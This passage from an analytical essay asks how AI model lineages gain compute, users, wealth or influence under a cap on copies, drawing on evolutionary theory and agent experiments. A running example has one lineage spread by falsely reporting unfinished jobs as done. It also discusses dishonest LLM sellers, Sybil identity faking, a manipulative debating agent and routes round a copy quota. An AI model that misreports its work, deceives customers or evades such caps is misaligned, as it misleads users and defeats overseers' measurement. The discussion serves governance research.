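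The equation also doesn't show why a lineage gains share. A and B will differ in many ways besides misreporting. For example, A may also write longer emails. With only two lineages, every trait that A has more of rises with A's share, whether or not any customer cares about it.

### What keeps A's share rising

A's share can keep growing only if its gains carry over from one period to the next. If the owner of the data centre resets each lineage to 1,000 chips at the start of every period, A's share rises to 51.2 per cent during each period and then returns to half. If the owner instead closes only a tenth of the gap between A's share and one half each period, A's share settles at about 60 per cent.

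Adler (2026), in *From episodes to populations*, makes a more general argument about carry-over. Physicists and chemists clean the apparatus between trials so that one result can't affect the next, which also suppresses the accumulation that evolution depends on. In Adler's model, the products stay in the pot. In one example, a compound AB lasts 10 generations, a compound ABAB lasts 50, and everything else apart from the base elements falls apart at once. Because AB lasts, it accumulates, so AB compounds meet more often and form ABAB, which accumulates further, although nothing in the pot copies itself. The example is idealised, but it separates carry-over from reproduction, and a frozen set of AI lineages has only carry-over.

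Selection also requires lineages to grow at different rates, and the difference has to go with a trait that lasts. Harper notes that if every lineage grows at the same rate, their shares stay the same, whatever they are. Learning can bring growth rates together. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its members choose it. A lineage where 80 per cent choose it grows about 10 per cent more slowly per generation. If that lineage learns its way to 70 per cent, it grows only about 2 per cent more slowly. The loss of growth in this model is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behaviour, so selection between lineages that learn the same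 behaviour fades well before they become identical.

Finally, the lineages have to compete for the same resource, and its value to each must not fall as it acquires more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists compute, capital and attention as resources that AI lineages compete for. A's share rises towards 100 per cent only if another chip is worth as much to A when it has 1,800 as when it had 1,000. With diminishing returns, B eventually gets more out of the next chip than A does.

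Suppose the owner divides the chips each period in proportion to revenue, and A earns 5 per cent more than B from the same number of chips. If twice the chips bring twice the revenue, this is the original example. Suppose instead that revenue rises with the square root of the chips, so that four times the chips bring twice the revenue. A's lead then stops growing when it has 10.25 per cent more chips than B, which is a share of 52.4 per cent. At that point A's extra chips raise its revenue by 5 per cent, and its 5 per cent advantage raises it by another 5 per cent. A therefore earns 10.25 per cent more than B, so its share of the chips stays the same.

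The result is very sensitive to how revenue scales with chips. If revenue rises with the 0.9th power of the chips, which is nearly proportional, A's share settles at 62 per cent. If it rises with the 1.1th power, so that big lineages get more out of each chip, there is a tipping point at a share of 38 per cent. A takes over if it starts above that share and loses to B if it starts below, even though A would earn more than B from the same number of chips. It would be useful to know whether the real exponent for AI systems is above or below 1.

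Growth laws of this kind come from work on the origin of life. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* recounts how Szathmáry, one of the three scientists behind the *Evolvable AI* proposal, and John Maynard Smith modelled molecules that grow in proportion to a power of their own concentration. RNA-like strands can behave this way because a strand tends to stick to others of its own kind, and a paired strand can't be copied, so each kind's growth slows as it becomes common. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* calls the outcome the "coexistence of everyone", a special case in which Darwinian selection does not occur.

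In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) found that coexistence has limits. In the simple power law, a type's growth rate tends to infinity as it becomes very rare, so it can never die out. (The square-root example above has the same flaw.) When they modelled the pairing of strands, a rare type had a finite maximum growth rate and went extinct if that was too low. They also added one type that doesn't slow itself down. If the total concentration then rises, that type absorbs the whole increase and the others stay where they were, even if it copies itself more slowly than they do. The model is about chemistry, but if the comparison holds, a single lineage with constant returns would take every chip that the owner adds to the data centre.

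A's advantage can also depend on how common A is for reasons unrelated to size. Misreporting, for example, may help only while it is rare enough that customers still trust reports. If A's 5 per cent edge fell by two points for each further tenth of the chips that A held, it would be gone when A reached 75 per cent. Zhang describes a similar effect among traders, where rational traders profit from the mistakes of less rational ones, so their advantage shrinks as they take over. In his worked example, the market settles with 37.5 per cent rational traders from any mixed starting point. If each type instead mainly harms the other, the same 37.5 per cent becomes a tipping point, and the market ends up with only one type. Zhang suggests that crowding, when many traders use similar data and models, could cause that switch.

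### Inequality without selection

Inequality is a state that can be measured from the shares at a single moment, while selection is a change that has to be linked to a trait. Either can occur without the other.

If A has 92 per cent of the chips and both lineages grow equally fast, the distribution is very unequal but there is no selection. At the start of the example, the distribution is perfectly equal and selection on misreporting is near its fastest. Selection can also reduce inequality. If B starts with 90 per cent of the chips and A grows 5 per cent faster, the shares become steadily more equal for 45 periods, and misreporting spreads throughout.

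Luck also produces inequality. Suppose a coin toss decides each period whether A or B gets the 5 per cent. After 100 periods, the larger lineage will typically have about 60 per cent of the chips, and A and B are equally likely to be the larger one. Misreporting per chip will have risen or fallen depending on which it is. To separate this from selection, Gardner recommends using each parent's expected growth over all possible outcomes. Both lineages have the same expected growth here, so the covariance is zero and the change is drift.

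To tell whether selection is happening, a regulator needs each lineage's share of compute on at least two dates, a measurement of the trait in each lineage, and enough lineages or periods to rule out chance. The level of concentration in the market for AI compute would be only weak evidence for or against selection on honesty.

### New variants without new copies

Selection among a fixed set of lineages eventually runs out of variation to act on. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls the replicator equation "non-innovative" because it only changes the weights of types that already exist. With twenty lineages, selection can do no better than the best of the twenty. In the example, the average growth factor starts at 1.025 and can never exceed A's 1.05. By a theorem of Ronald Fisher, which *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives from the Price equation, the average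 rises in each period by the variance of the growth factors divided by their mean. The rise is 0.0006 in the first period and less than a thirtieth of that after 100 periods, when A has nearly everything.

In practice, developers update their systems, and they can do so without adding copies, by retraining a model where it runs or rewriting its prompt. In the Price equation, the transmission term counts the effect of such updates. Suppose that A's developers cut its misreporting from 50 to 40 per cent during the first period, while A's compute grows as before. Selection adds 0.5 points to the average per chip and transmission takes away 5.1, so the average falls to 25.4 per cent. That one update offsets about as much as selection would add in ten periods at this rate, which is encouraging if the developers want honest reports and measure whether they are getting them.

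Retraining can also push the other way unintentionally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to a single model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward good answers. The population is the model's possible answers, each weighted by its probability. An answer's growth factor is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The number of models stays at one throughout.

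Soubki and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Most versions of the training added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. They then tested every model with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less accurate hints, or with none, were hardly affected. The covariances, added up over 100 training steps, matched the measured change to within 3.3 percentage points.

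Following the hints was not part of the reward, but it spread because it often coincided with being right, much as Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, bred only for tameness, also acquired floppy ears and spotted coats. The experiment used a very small model and an easy task, and Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes after the fact, not to forecast them. But the same mechanism would apply to A and B if their developers trained them on customer ratings, and it requires no extra copies or chips.

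Retraining of this kind selects among behaviours the model already shows some of the time. In a simulation with a fixed table of possible answers, Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't become more common if none of the answers show it, however much the reward would have favoured it. Wholly new behaviour has to come from elsewhere, such as new training data, a rewritten prompt or a merger with another model.

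Frank shows that the Price equation can be nested, because the change within one member of a population may itself result from selection among its parts. The transmission term for lineage A can therefore include the selection among its copies that a quota allows. Each copy's change can in turn include selection among its possible answers, which can continue even if the copies are frozen.

Retraining can spread a trait while each lineage's share of compute stays constant. Suppose that B's developers notice after 50 periods that A's cheerful reports win customers, and retrain B until it also misreports 50 per cent of its unfinished jobs. If A's edge came from misreporting, the edge disappears and A's share stays at 92 per cent. Neither lineage gains a copy or a chip from then on, but the average misreporting rate per copy, which had stayed at 30 per cent, is now 50 per cent.

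## How can a lineage gain compute, users, wealth or influence without more copies?

Lineage A has gained chips so far because customers liked its reports and the data centre's owner gave more chips to lineages that earned more revenue. A lineage under a cap can also gain users, wealth or influence, and attracting customers is only one way to gain compute. It can also get more out of each copy it already has, though how much more depends on what the inspector counts as a copy.

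### What counts as one copy?

A cap would most naturally count running processes, but processes differ enormously in how much they do. An owner can run a process faster, give it a larger model, or let it reason for longer before it answers. One process can hold many conversations in parallel or serve many users in turn. It can also start helper agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of a job.

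Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* is named after an aspen grove in Utah, where about 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so either a trunk or the whole grove could count as the individual. Kulveit finds the same ambiguity in AI, where the individual might be one conversation, everything that runs on one trained model, or a family of successive models that keep their name and character. He also considers treating the leading AI systems as one loosely coordinated whole, because developers train them in such similar ways.

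*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses finer distinctions drawn by the philosopher David Chalmers. A virtual instance is a model running on a single conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a series of virtual instances that handle the same conversation in turn. If a provider switches a customer from a cheap model to a stronger one halfway through, the conversation involves two virtual instances but one thread. The number of machines would not determine the number of copies, since no single piece of hardware corresponds to one conversation.

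When Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed experts about future AI minds for *Futures with Digital Minds*, they struggled to find a suitable criterion and decided that most answers would not depend much on it. That may be right for a forecast, but a cap gives owners a reason to redesign their systems around whatever definition the regulator picks.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) separates the number of individuals from the amount of cognitive work done. One model on one cluster of chips might supply conversation for a hundred "virtual friends", and Shiller would count a hundred individuals because he is interested in people's relationships with them. Counting computations avoids the question of identity, but someone must still decide what a given number of computations amounts to.

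To see how much the definition matters, suppose lineage A runs one model in 100 processes. Each process holds 20 conversations at once, and each conversation has started four sub-agents that run inside the same processes.

| What the inspector counts | Lineage A's total |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Running processes | 100 |
| Conversations | 2,000 |
| Conversations and sub-agents | 10,000 |

With a quota of 100, A complies if the inspector counts processes but exceeds the quota a hundredfold if the inspector also counts sub-agents. Owners can also get around a limit on processes by running more conversations in each one, and a limit on conversations by making each one longer, faster or smarter.

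Sub-agents also make it hard to say afterwards who did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, somebody approves an illegal route through a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls. The assistant and its copies could be one actor or eighteen, depending on whether they act as one agent or pursue separate tasks with separate memories.

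### A thousand fast copies and a thousand slow ones

Suppose lineages A and B each have 1,000 copies and their models are equally good, but A's copies run ten times faster. A task that takes one of B's copies ten hours takes one of A's an hour. Working around the clock, B's copies finish 2,400 such tasks a day and A's finish 24,000, so A does 91 per cent of the work with half the copies.

B would need 10,000 copies to match A's output, and it would still lose some jobs to A. A fast copy can do the work of ten slow ones by giving each of ten jobs a tenth of its time, provided it has the memory to keep ten jobs open. Ten slow copies can't match a fast one when each step of a job depends on the step before. If such a job takes one of B's copies ten days, it takes ten of them ten days too, while A finishes it in one. Speed may also matter a good deal in bargaining. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev,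 Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that personal assistants may come to negotiate with each other at ever higher frequency, as trading programs do on stock exchanges.

If A is faster because each copy has ten times as many chips, you can see the difference by counting chips. If A is faster because its developers wrote better software, A and B may have the same number of chips and copies and differ only in output.

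Larger models also have an advantage in bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had six versions of Qwen2.5 haggle with each other over consumer goods. The versions ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the larger ones got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

Longer reasoning helps in some tasks. Agents in the simulated market, for example, got more sums right when they wrote more. But such gains can taper off. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect that where this happens with premium services, a cheaper one will be good enough for most routine work.

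Sharp and colleagues also review research on running many agents in parallel. More agents tend to do better on complex tasks, especially the harder ones, but the benefit of adding more can fall sharply when the agents are very similar, because their outputs overlap. Copies in one lineage are about as similar as agents can be. If that research applies to them, A's 101st copy could be much less useful than its first, and A's owner would lose little by obeying the cap and spending the money on improving the existing 100.

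### Compute

Compute is the clearest case of one lineage gaining at another's expense, at least in the short run. While a data centre is full, a chip used by lineage A can't be used by lineage B. Over several years the supply of chips grows, so both can gain chips while A's share rises.

Owners usually decide which agents get compute, but agents can also decide among themselves. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents each had a separate program to rebuild but shared one machine for running code. Each agent had a deadline, normally 25 minutes, and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine. Before each allocation, the agents could send each other private messages, and then they voted on the order. The number of agents stayed at five, so any advantage had to come from something other than having more copies.

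In one variation, an agent started with 500 more credits than the rest. When the agents ran on GLM-5.3, the richer agent won 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its credits, but only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. Equal chances would have given it 20 per cent. Over the whole run it won 34 per cent of rounds, somewhat more than its 27 per cent share of the credits. So credits did buy compute, but with GLM-5.3 the richer agent spent its lead early and then won less often than chance. With some other models the advantage lasted.

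Agents also gained compute through goodwill. Kumar and colleagues had told them to treat bids as the main signal, yet agents running on the newer models also traded favours and formed alliances. They did so only if they could remember earlier rounds. With memory, GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27 per cent of rounds and offered or honoured favours in 18 per cent, and without memory they never did either. In a few per cent of rounds, agents on some models gave a turn to an ally over a rival with a similar claim. Smaller, cheaper models showed almost none of this, even when made to reason for longer. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the pattern holds outside the experiment, people who use cheaper agents may be shut out by alliances their agents can't join.

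The owner of a single data centre can easily measure each lineage's compute in chip-hours. Measuring it is harder when a lineage runs on several companies' clouds and on its customers' own machines, because an inspector then needs records that link all these copies to one lineage.

### Users

Users can hire two lineages at once, so A can gain a user without B losing one, though each task normally goes to only one of them. Users pay fees, which buy compute, and their conversations provide training data. Sharp and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a dominant firm uses its data to build better agents, which attract more users, who generate more data. They also note that newcomers could compete more easily if powerful agents become widely available and keep getting cheaper to run.

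Some of the most relevant evidence comes from markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, where customers often can't tell what they needed even after paying. A's customers are in the same position when they read that a job is finished. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports experiments in which language models played both the expert sellers and the customers. The sellers were dishonest by default, and also when told to maximise their own earnings. When the same agents met repeatedly, sellers quickly learned to cut prices, and customers bought once prices were low enough, even though sellers still had reasons to cheat them. The market became much more concentrated, with single sellers drawing the vast majority of customers. Low prices seem to have attracted those customers more than honesty did.

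A lineage's users are easy to count in principle, but lineages can rank differently depending on whether the measure is accounts, paying customers or tokens processed. Many accounts are not separate users. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

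### Wealth

A lineage can gain wealth without another lineage losing any, because trade usually leaves both sides better off. But when two sides haggle over a price, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves.

Zhu and colleagues had nine language models negotiate prices for real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget, and each model played both roles against every other. They then compared a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers facing the strong buyer took in 9.5 per cent less on average than the strong model did when it sold to itself. Weak buyers facing the strong seller paid about 2 per cent more.

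A lineage's income depends on its margin and on how many deals it closes, and a trait that improves one can hurt the other. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals and did not earn the most. GPT-4.1 balanced the two better and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model, compared with about 9.6 times for most models.

*Project Deal* (2026) tested outside a simulation whether stronger models get better deals. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. In the version of the market that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller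 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Someone who sold one item and bought another would therefore have been about $5 better off with Opus, in a market where the average price was $20.

Hardly anyone could tell whether Opus or Haiku had made their deals. People rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on a seven-point scale and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

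This matters for selection on lineages because the $5 goes to the person the agent represents. The lineage gains only if that person notices and chooses the same model again, or tells others about it. A lineage may therefore gain very little from a real advantage that users can't see, but A gains a good deal from its false reports because every customer sees them.

The law determines whether a lineage could have wealth of its own. Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation" that people would own and AI systems would run, and that could hold money and compute in its own name. They expect selection among these companies, with badly run ones wasting their resources, running out of compute and "dying", while those whose AI managers share a coherent set of goals survive. A legal register of these companies would make their wealth easier to measure. It would also let a lineage's earnings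 pay for its compute directly, without passing through a user or developer who might spend them on something else. Their account is a prediction from economic reasoning, in which selection acts on companies regardless of how many copies each one runs.

### Influence

One well-placed copy can have a lot of influence. Reid and colleagues describe research in which a single persuasive, adversarial agent joined a group of agents debating the answers to questions. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of its members switched to a false answer.

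Agents that do business with strangers will often rely on reputation, and a good reputation brings in users and money. Reid and colleagues worry about *reputation capture*, in which well-known agents attract more business and therefore more reviews, which bring in still more business regardless of quality. The strength of this effect depends on how customers use the reviews. Suppose A has 60 reviews and B has 40, and both do equally good work. If each new customer chooses at random in proportion to the number of reviews, A's expected share stays at 60 per cent. If every customer picks the agent with more reviews, A gets all the new ones and has 960 of the first 1,000. The concentration in the credence-goods experiments looks more like the second case, although prices may explain it.

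A lineage can also fake its reputation. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers many identities and has them vouch for each other. A cap on processes doesn't prevent this, because a lineage with 100 copies can register 10,000 identities. Any system that counts endorsements would then overestimate the lineage's support, even though the lineage has added no copies.

Agents can also change the environment in which other agents work, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. It includes marketplaces, tool registries and shared habits. In the coding experiment, one agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. On a larger scale, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for signs of AI authorship in the servers that connect agents to outside tools. The share of servers with such signs rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

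In *substrate capture*, some agents gain disproportionate influence over this environment and use that influence to entrench their position, for example by shaping the tool registries and conventions that newcomers have to adopt. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed this at scale. The rise in AI-written tools shows that agents can influence what other agents use, but it doesn't show that any one lineage benefits.

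A lineage can also influence its successors. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI developers sometimes train their models on the output of leading rivals. Kulveit thinks a developer with enough fine-tuning data could probably recreate one model's character fairly faithfully in another. A lineage could then pass on its traits without passing on its weights (the numbers that training produces), so an inspector who traced weights would miss the inheritance.

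Influence over a given decision is contested, because two lineages that want opposite decisions from the same committee can't both get their way. Total influence can still grow as people hand over more decisions to AI. Influence is the hardest of the four to measure, because what agents say is a poor guide to how much they have. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) notes that agents may describe loans that never change a balance or elect an officeholder with no authority, while one short command can shut another agent out of production. An inspector would have to track what each agent's actions made possible or impossible for the others.

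### The loop between capability, money and compute

Tomašev and colleagues warn that these conversions could form a loop, in which economic advantage is used to buy more capable agents, which then extract more money. The loop requires no extra copies. The evidence varies considerably from step to step.

The best-supported step is that capability earns money. Stronger models got better prices in simulated and real markets, and Tomašev and colleagues cite Zhu's result as support. The evidence covers only haggling over consumer goods, and the gains went to users.

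*Money buys compute.* Companies buy chips with revenue, and richer agents won more machine time in the coding experiment, at least early on. It is conjecture that a lineage's own earnings will return to it as compute, since that depends on owners and users, or on a legal form like the one Arbel and colleagues propose.

*Compute raises capability.* Larger models bargain better, and longer reasoning and more parallel agents help in some tasks. The size of these gains is much less certain, and it determines whether a lineage can use them to get still more compute.

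As when the owner divided chips by revenue, a lineage's lead keeps growing only if revenue rises more than in proportion to chips. Suppose A starts with 10 per cent more chips than B and so earns 12 per cent more revenue, and each lineage spends its revenue from one period on chips for the next. A's lead in chips then grows to 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent, and doubles in four periods.

Zhu's figures allow a very rough estimate for haggling. Against the same strong opponent, the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters took in 0.8 per cent more as a seller than the version with 7 billion, and paid 1.1 per cent less as a buyer. Doubling the model's size was therefore worth about 1.9 per cent of the price to a merchant who buys and then resells. If the merchant's usual margin is 5 per cent, profit rises by a bit more than a third for roughly twice the compute, which is not enough to keep the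 loop going. Where margins are below 1.9 per cent, profit more than doubles, and the loop could sustain itself. The estimate uses two small, outdated models and ignores differences in how many deals they close, so it supports only the general conclusion that the loop is most dangerous in fast trade on thin margins.

Fast copies would be well suited to such trade. An agent that makes 2 per cent on each round of buying and selling and reinvests everything doubles its money in 35 rounds. A copy that trades ten times faster does this in a tenth of the time, if the market can absorb the trades.

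### Where the loop breaks

One limit is that a market offers only so many good deals, and an agent that has already found the best price gains nothing from more reasoning. Wealth can also make agents careless. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and got a discount nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some revealed their budget, and the seller then raised its offer towards that figure. These results, together with the agent that spent its extra credits too early, suggest that language models don't automatically turn a financial lead into a lasting one, though better models may well learn to.

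Owners can also break the loop by keeping the proceeds. In the example where 10 per cent more chips bring in 12 per cent more revenue, suppose A's owner takes half of the extra revenue as profit. A's lead then falls from 10 per cent to 6, then 3.6, and is below 1 per cent after five periods. The agent that made 2 per cent a round would have gained only 70 per cent after 35 rounds if its owner had withdrawn the profit each time. But commercial owners have some reason to reinvest in whatever pays best, and an owner who keeps withdrawing profit may fall behind one who reinvests it.

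Rivals can end A's advantage by copying its method. B did this when its developers retrained it to misreport, although that also spread the misreporting. Information is cheap to copy, and Vincent and colleagues argue that competition therefore drives its price towards zero.

Copying a better method doesn't necessarily make lineages more equal, though. Vincent and colleagues expect that when everyone can use the same information, most of its value will go to those with the capital to exploit it at scale. If one lineage invents a better way to bargain and all the others adopt it, the lineage with the most chips may profit more than the inventor.

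## Is resource share or head count the better measure of fitness?

A lineage that gains chips and customers while staying at 100 copies is growing by resource share but not by head count. Biologists faced the same problem with plants, because it can be unclear how many individual plants fill a field.

### Van Valen's two seedlings

In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the biologist Van Valen imagined two grass seedlings. Each spreads by sending up side shoots until it fills its own field. In one field the shoots stay joined, and in the other the connections break. If each field has 10,000 shoots, the first holds one plant and the second holds 10,000, so by head count the second seedling was far fitter. Yet Van Valen thought the biological difference between the fields was trivial. Counting every shoot as an individual doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to decide how many individuals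 a bush contains.

He concluded that how a population divides its energy among individuals matters little, and that fitness should mean control of energy. A comparable case for AI is one lineage that runs a single system on 1,000 chips and another that runs 1,000 copies on one chip each.

Van Valen thought head count had become standard partly by historical accident. Genetics developed precise theories before ecology did, and breeding experiments compare individuals of about the same size, so it was easy to overlook that the individual is a weaker unit for broader comparisons. He pointed out that a group of animals could evolve much larger bodies, drive every competitor out of its habitat, and end up with fewer individuals. Lenski's bacteria partly fit this pattern, becoming larger and fewer as they became fitter.

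He thought biologists had missed a component of fitness called expansion, which is a change in the size of a single unit as it persists, with size best measured by the energy the unit controls. On this view, death is the extreme case of negative expansion, and all evolution consists of some units expanding more than others. If a rule fixes the number of copies in each lineage, one lineage can gain on another only by expanding.

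His main real example was the human blood group A. In a 1972 projection, the gene variants for it fell from 21.5 to 20.5 per cent of the total in about 35 years, because they were less common in the large populations that were growing fastest. No population had died out, no new one had formed, and blood group had nothing to do with the growth. The example shows that selection can act on groups that persist, but it is a weaker case against head count than the seedlings. Those populations grew because people had children, so a census would have recorded the change.

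Van Valen also distinguished the energy an organism controls from the part it can use to grow and reproduce, which he called expansive energy and equated with fitness. Suppose lineage A has 1,200 chips and needs 1,150 of them to serve its current customers, while B has 800 and needs 600. A controls 60 per cent of the compute, but B has 200 chips left for free trials or training a successor, and A has only 50. On this view B is fitter even though A is bigger, because fitness depends on how a lineage will grow, not on its share of resources at one moment.

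### Is compute the energy of AI?

Van Valen chose energy because he thought organisms pursue every other resource, such as water, phosphorus or space, as a means to energy. He called these *surrogate resources*. A desert plant has more sunlight than it can use, and it competes for water only because water lets it use more of that light. The brachiopod *Lingula*, a shelled sea animal, competes for phosphorus to build its shell, but another suitable material would do as well.

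Compute resembles energy because only one lineage can use a given hour of a chip's time, just as sunlight absorbed by one leaf can't reach the plant below. But compute probably fails Van Valen's test for the ultimate resource. A commercial owner would sell a lineage's chips if the money earned more elsewhere, so for the owner compute is a surrogate for money. A lineage that owns nothing needs whatever persuades people to keep running it, which may be good work, a low price, or optimistic reports. No single resource obviously plays the role for AI lineages that energy plays for organisms.

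The total supply differs too. Van Valen believed that the energy available to life has stayed constant to within a factor of ten over geological time, so one species can gain energy only if others lose it. The supply of chips grows, but this weakens his argument only somewhat, because the replicator equation uses only shares. Still, B's owner may feel no pressure to respond to a falling share while B's absolute numbers are rising.

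### Fitness over a longer horizon

A lineage can have a large share this year and nothing in three years' time. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, published in 1980, therefore defined fitness over the whole future:

*F* = ∫ *e*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 (now) onwards without limit

- *e*(*t*) is the expansive energy that the unit can expect to have at time *t*, given what is known now.
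- *w*(*t*) is a weight that determines how much energy at time *t* counts. It can take any form, as long as it is the same for every unit in the comparison. Van Valen himself would have chosen a weight that declines exponentially at a low rate.

For an AI lineage, *e*(*t*) could be the chips it can expect to have left over for growth. Suppose misreporting gives lineage A 100 spare chips, but customers may find out, and in any year A runs a risk of losing everything at a rate of 20 per cent. B reports honestly, has 60 spare chips and runs the same risk at a rate of 2 per cent. The expected numbers after *t* years are 100*e*⁻⁰·²ᵗ and 60*e*⁻⁰·⁰²ᵗ (here *e* is the constant 2.718). If the weight declines at a rate *k*, the integrals come to:

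*F* for A = 100 / (0.2 + *k*)  and  *F* for B = 60 / (0.02 + *k*)

At *k* = 0.02, A scores 455 and B scores 1,500. At *k* = 0.5, which gives almost no weight to anything more than a few years away, A scores 143 and B scores 115. The ranking switches at *k* = 0.25. So lineage A is fitter if we care about the next year or two, and B is much fitter if we care about the next twenty.

Van Valen didn't think this ambiguity could be removed. In his view, selection runs on many time scales at once, and a strategy that does best on average in the short run may be a bad way to avoid extinction in the long run. Although he was proposing a new definition of fitness, he concluded that no concept of fitness can be both general and precise. This applies to compute as much as to energy, so a regulator who measures fitness by share of compute still has to choose a time horizon.

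### Counting an aspen grove

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, Bouchard (2008) proposed measuring fitness by how long a lineage lasts compared with others. He made the quaking aspen a well-known example among philosophers of biology. Besides making seeds, an aspen sends out roots from which new trunks grow, and the joined trunks pass nutrients to one another. The clone grows and persists instead of producing more individuals. It takes over ground faster than its competitors and can survive for thousands of years.

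Pando, the Utah grove with 47,000 trunks, is the extreme case because it is one plant by the strictest head count. It covers 106 acres and weighs more than 13 million pounds, nearly three times as much as the largest giant sequoia, according to a Discover article by the researchers who named it.

Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, accepted that selection can happen without reproduction but rejected the aspen as an example. An aspen grove grows because its trunks produce more trunks. The trunks vary a little, and the variants that do well spread through the grove. The grove's growth is therefore reproduction at the scale of the trunk, and a count of trunks would record it.

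Someone defending head count for AI can also choose a smaller unit. If counting processes misses lineage A's gains, the inspector can count conversations, sub-agents or individual calculations instead. But the smaller the unit, the closer the count comes to a measure of compute. Similarly, counting an aspen's trunks, then its leaves, then its cells gives better and better approximations of how much living material it has, which is roughly what Van Valen wanted to measure. Head count and resource share therefore disagree partly because of the size of the unit, and they disagree most when units are large and vary a lot in size, as running copies of an AI system do.

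Some botanists have held that only genetically distinct plants should count as individuals in evolution. One of them, Daniel Janzen, argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one seed are in effect a single very large tree without a trunk. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) replied that by the same reasoning a dividing bacterium doesn't reproduce unless it mutates, although bacteria plainly evolve. If the plants that grow from a strawberry's runners vary and pass on their differences, that is enough for Darwinian change, whatever one calls the process. Copies of a model are usually identical, but on Godfrey-Smith's argument that is no reason to treat 100 of them as one.

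Head count captures a survival advantage that measures of resources, such as energy, leave out. *Making the most of clade selection* (Doolittle, 2016) describes bacteria in a vessel that suddenly loses almost all its contents. A type with more cells is more likely to have a survivor. Similarly, suppose a disaster leaves each copy of an AI lineage an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving. On the same total compute, a lineage with one big copy has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, and one with 100 small copies has about a 63 per cent chance. Doolittle argued more broadly that numbers, geographical spread and variety all help a group of species to last, and that growth alone, which Van Valen had emphasised, doesn't measure the group's success.

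Head count matters less for software than for bacteria, because developers can store a model in a file and restart it. An AI lineage can survive for years with no copies running if somebody keeps the file and later has a reason to use it. Its protection probably comes from being spread among many owners and customers. A hundred copies are safer at 100 firms than at a single firm that may switch supplier.

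### Selection without parents

Papale has since used a simulation to test the idea of selection without reproduction. In the model, which Papale and colleagues published in October 2026, nothing copies itself. The environment produces two types of unit at random, each at its own basic rate. Some units change the place where they appear in a way that makes their type more likely to appear there later. Biologists call this *niche construction*, and the usual example is a beaver's dam. At regular intervals the program wipes out all the units, so only the changed environment links one batch to the next.

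Here, the builders are the type that is better at changing its environment, and the rivals are the other type. Papale and colleagues first gave the rivals twice the builders' basic rate of production. When only the builders could change the environment and resources were unlimited, builders made up 83 per cent of the units after two wipeouts. When the rivals could also change it, but half as well, they led at first and the builders overtook them later. With limited resources, the builders needed more than a dozen wipeouts to reach a comparable share.

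The next runs gave both types the same rate of production but let the rivals last 20 time steps and the builders only 10, with a wipeout every 50 steps:

- If neither type changed the environment, the rivals dominated because they lasted longer.
- If only the builders changed it, the builders soon dominated.
- If both did, and the builders were twice as good at it, the two types ended up about equally common.
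- If the builders' ability was then doubled, they dominated even before the first wipeout.

The last set of runs had 100 linked places, and builders started in only one of them. At each wipeout, a unit had a 1 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring place instead of disappearing. Builders were the more common type overall after 20 wipeouts and occupied nearly the whole grid after 35.

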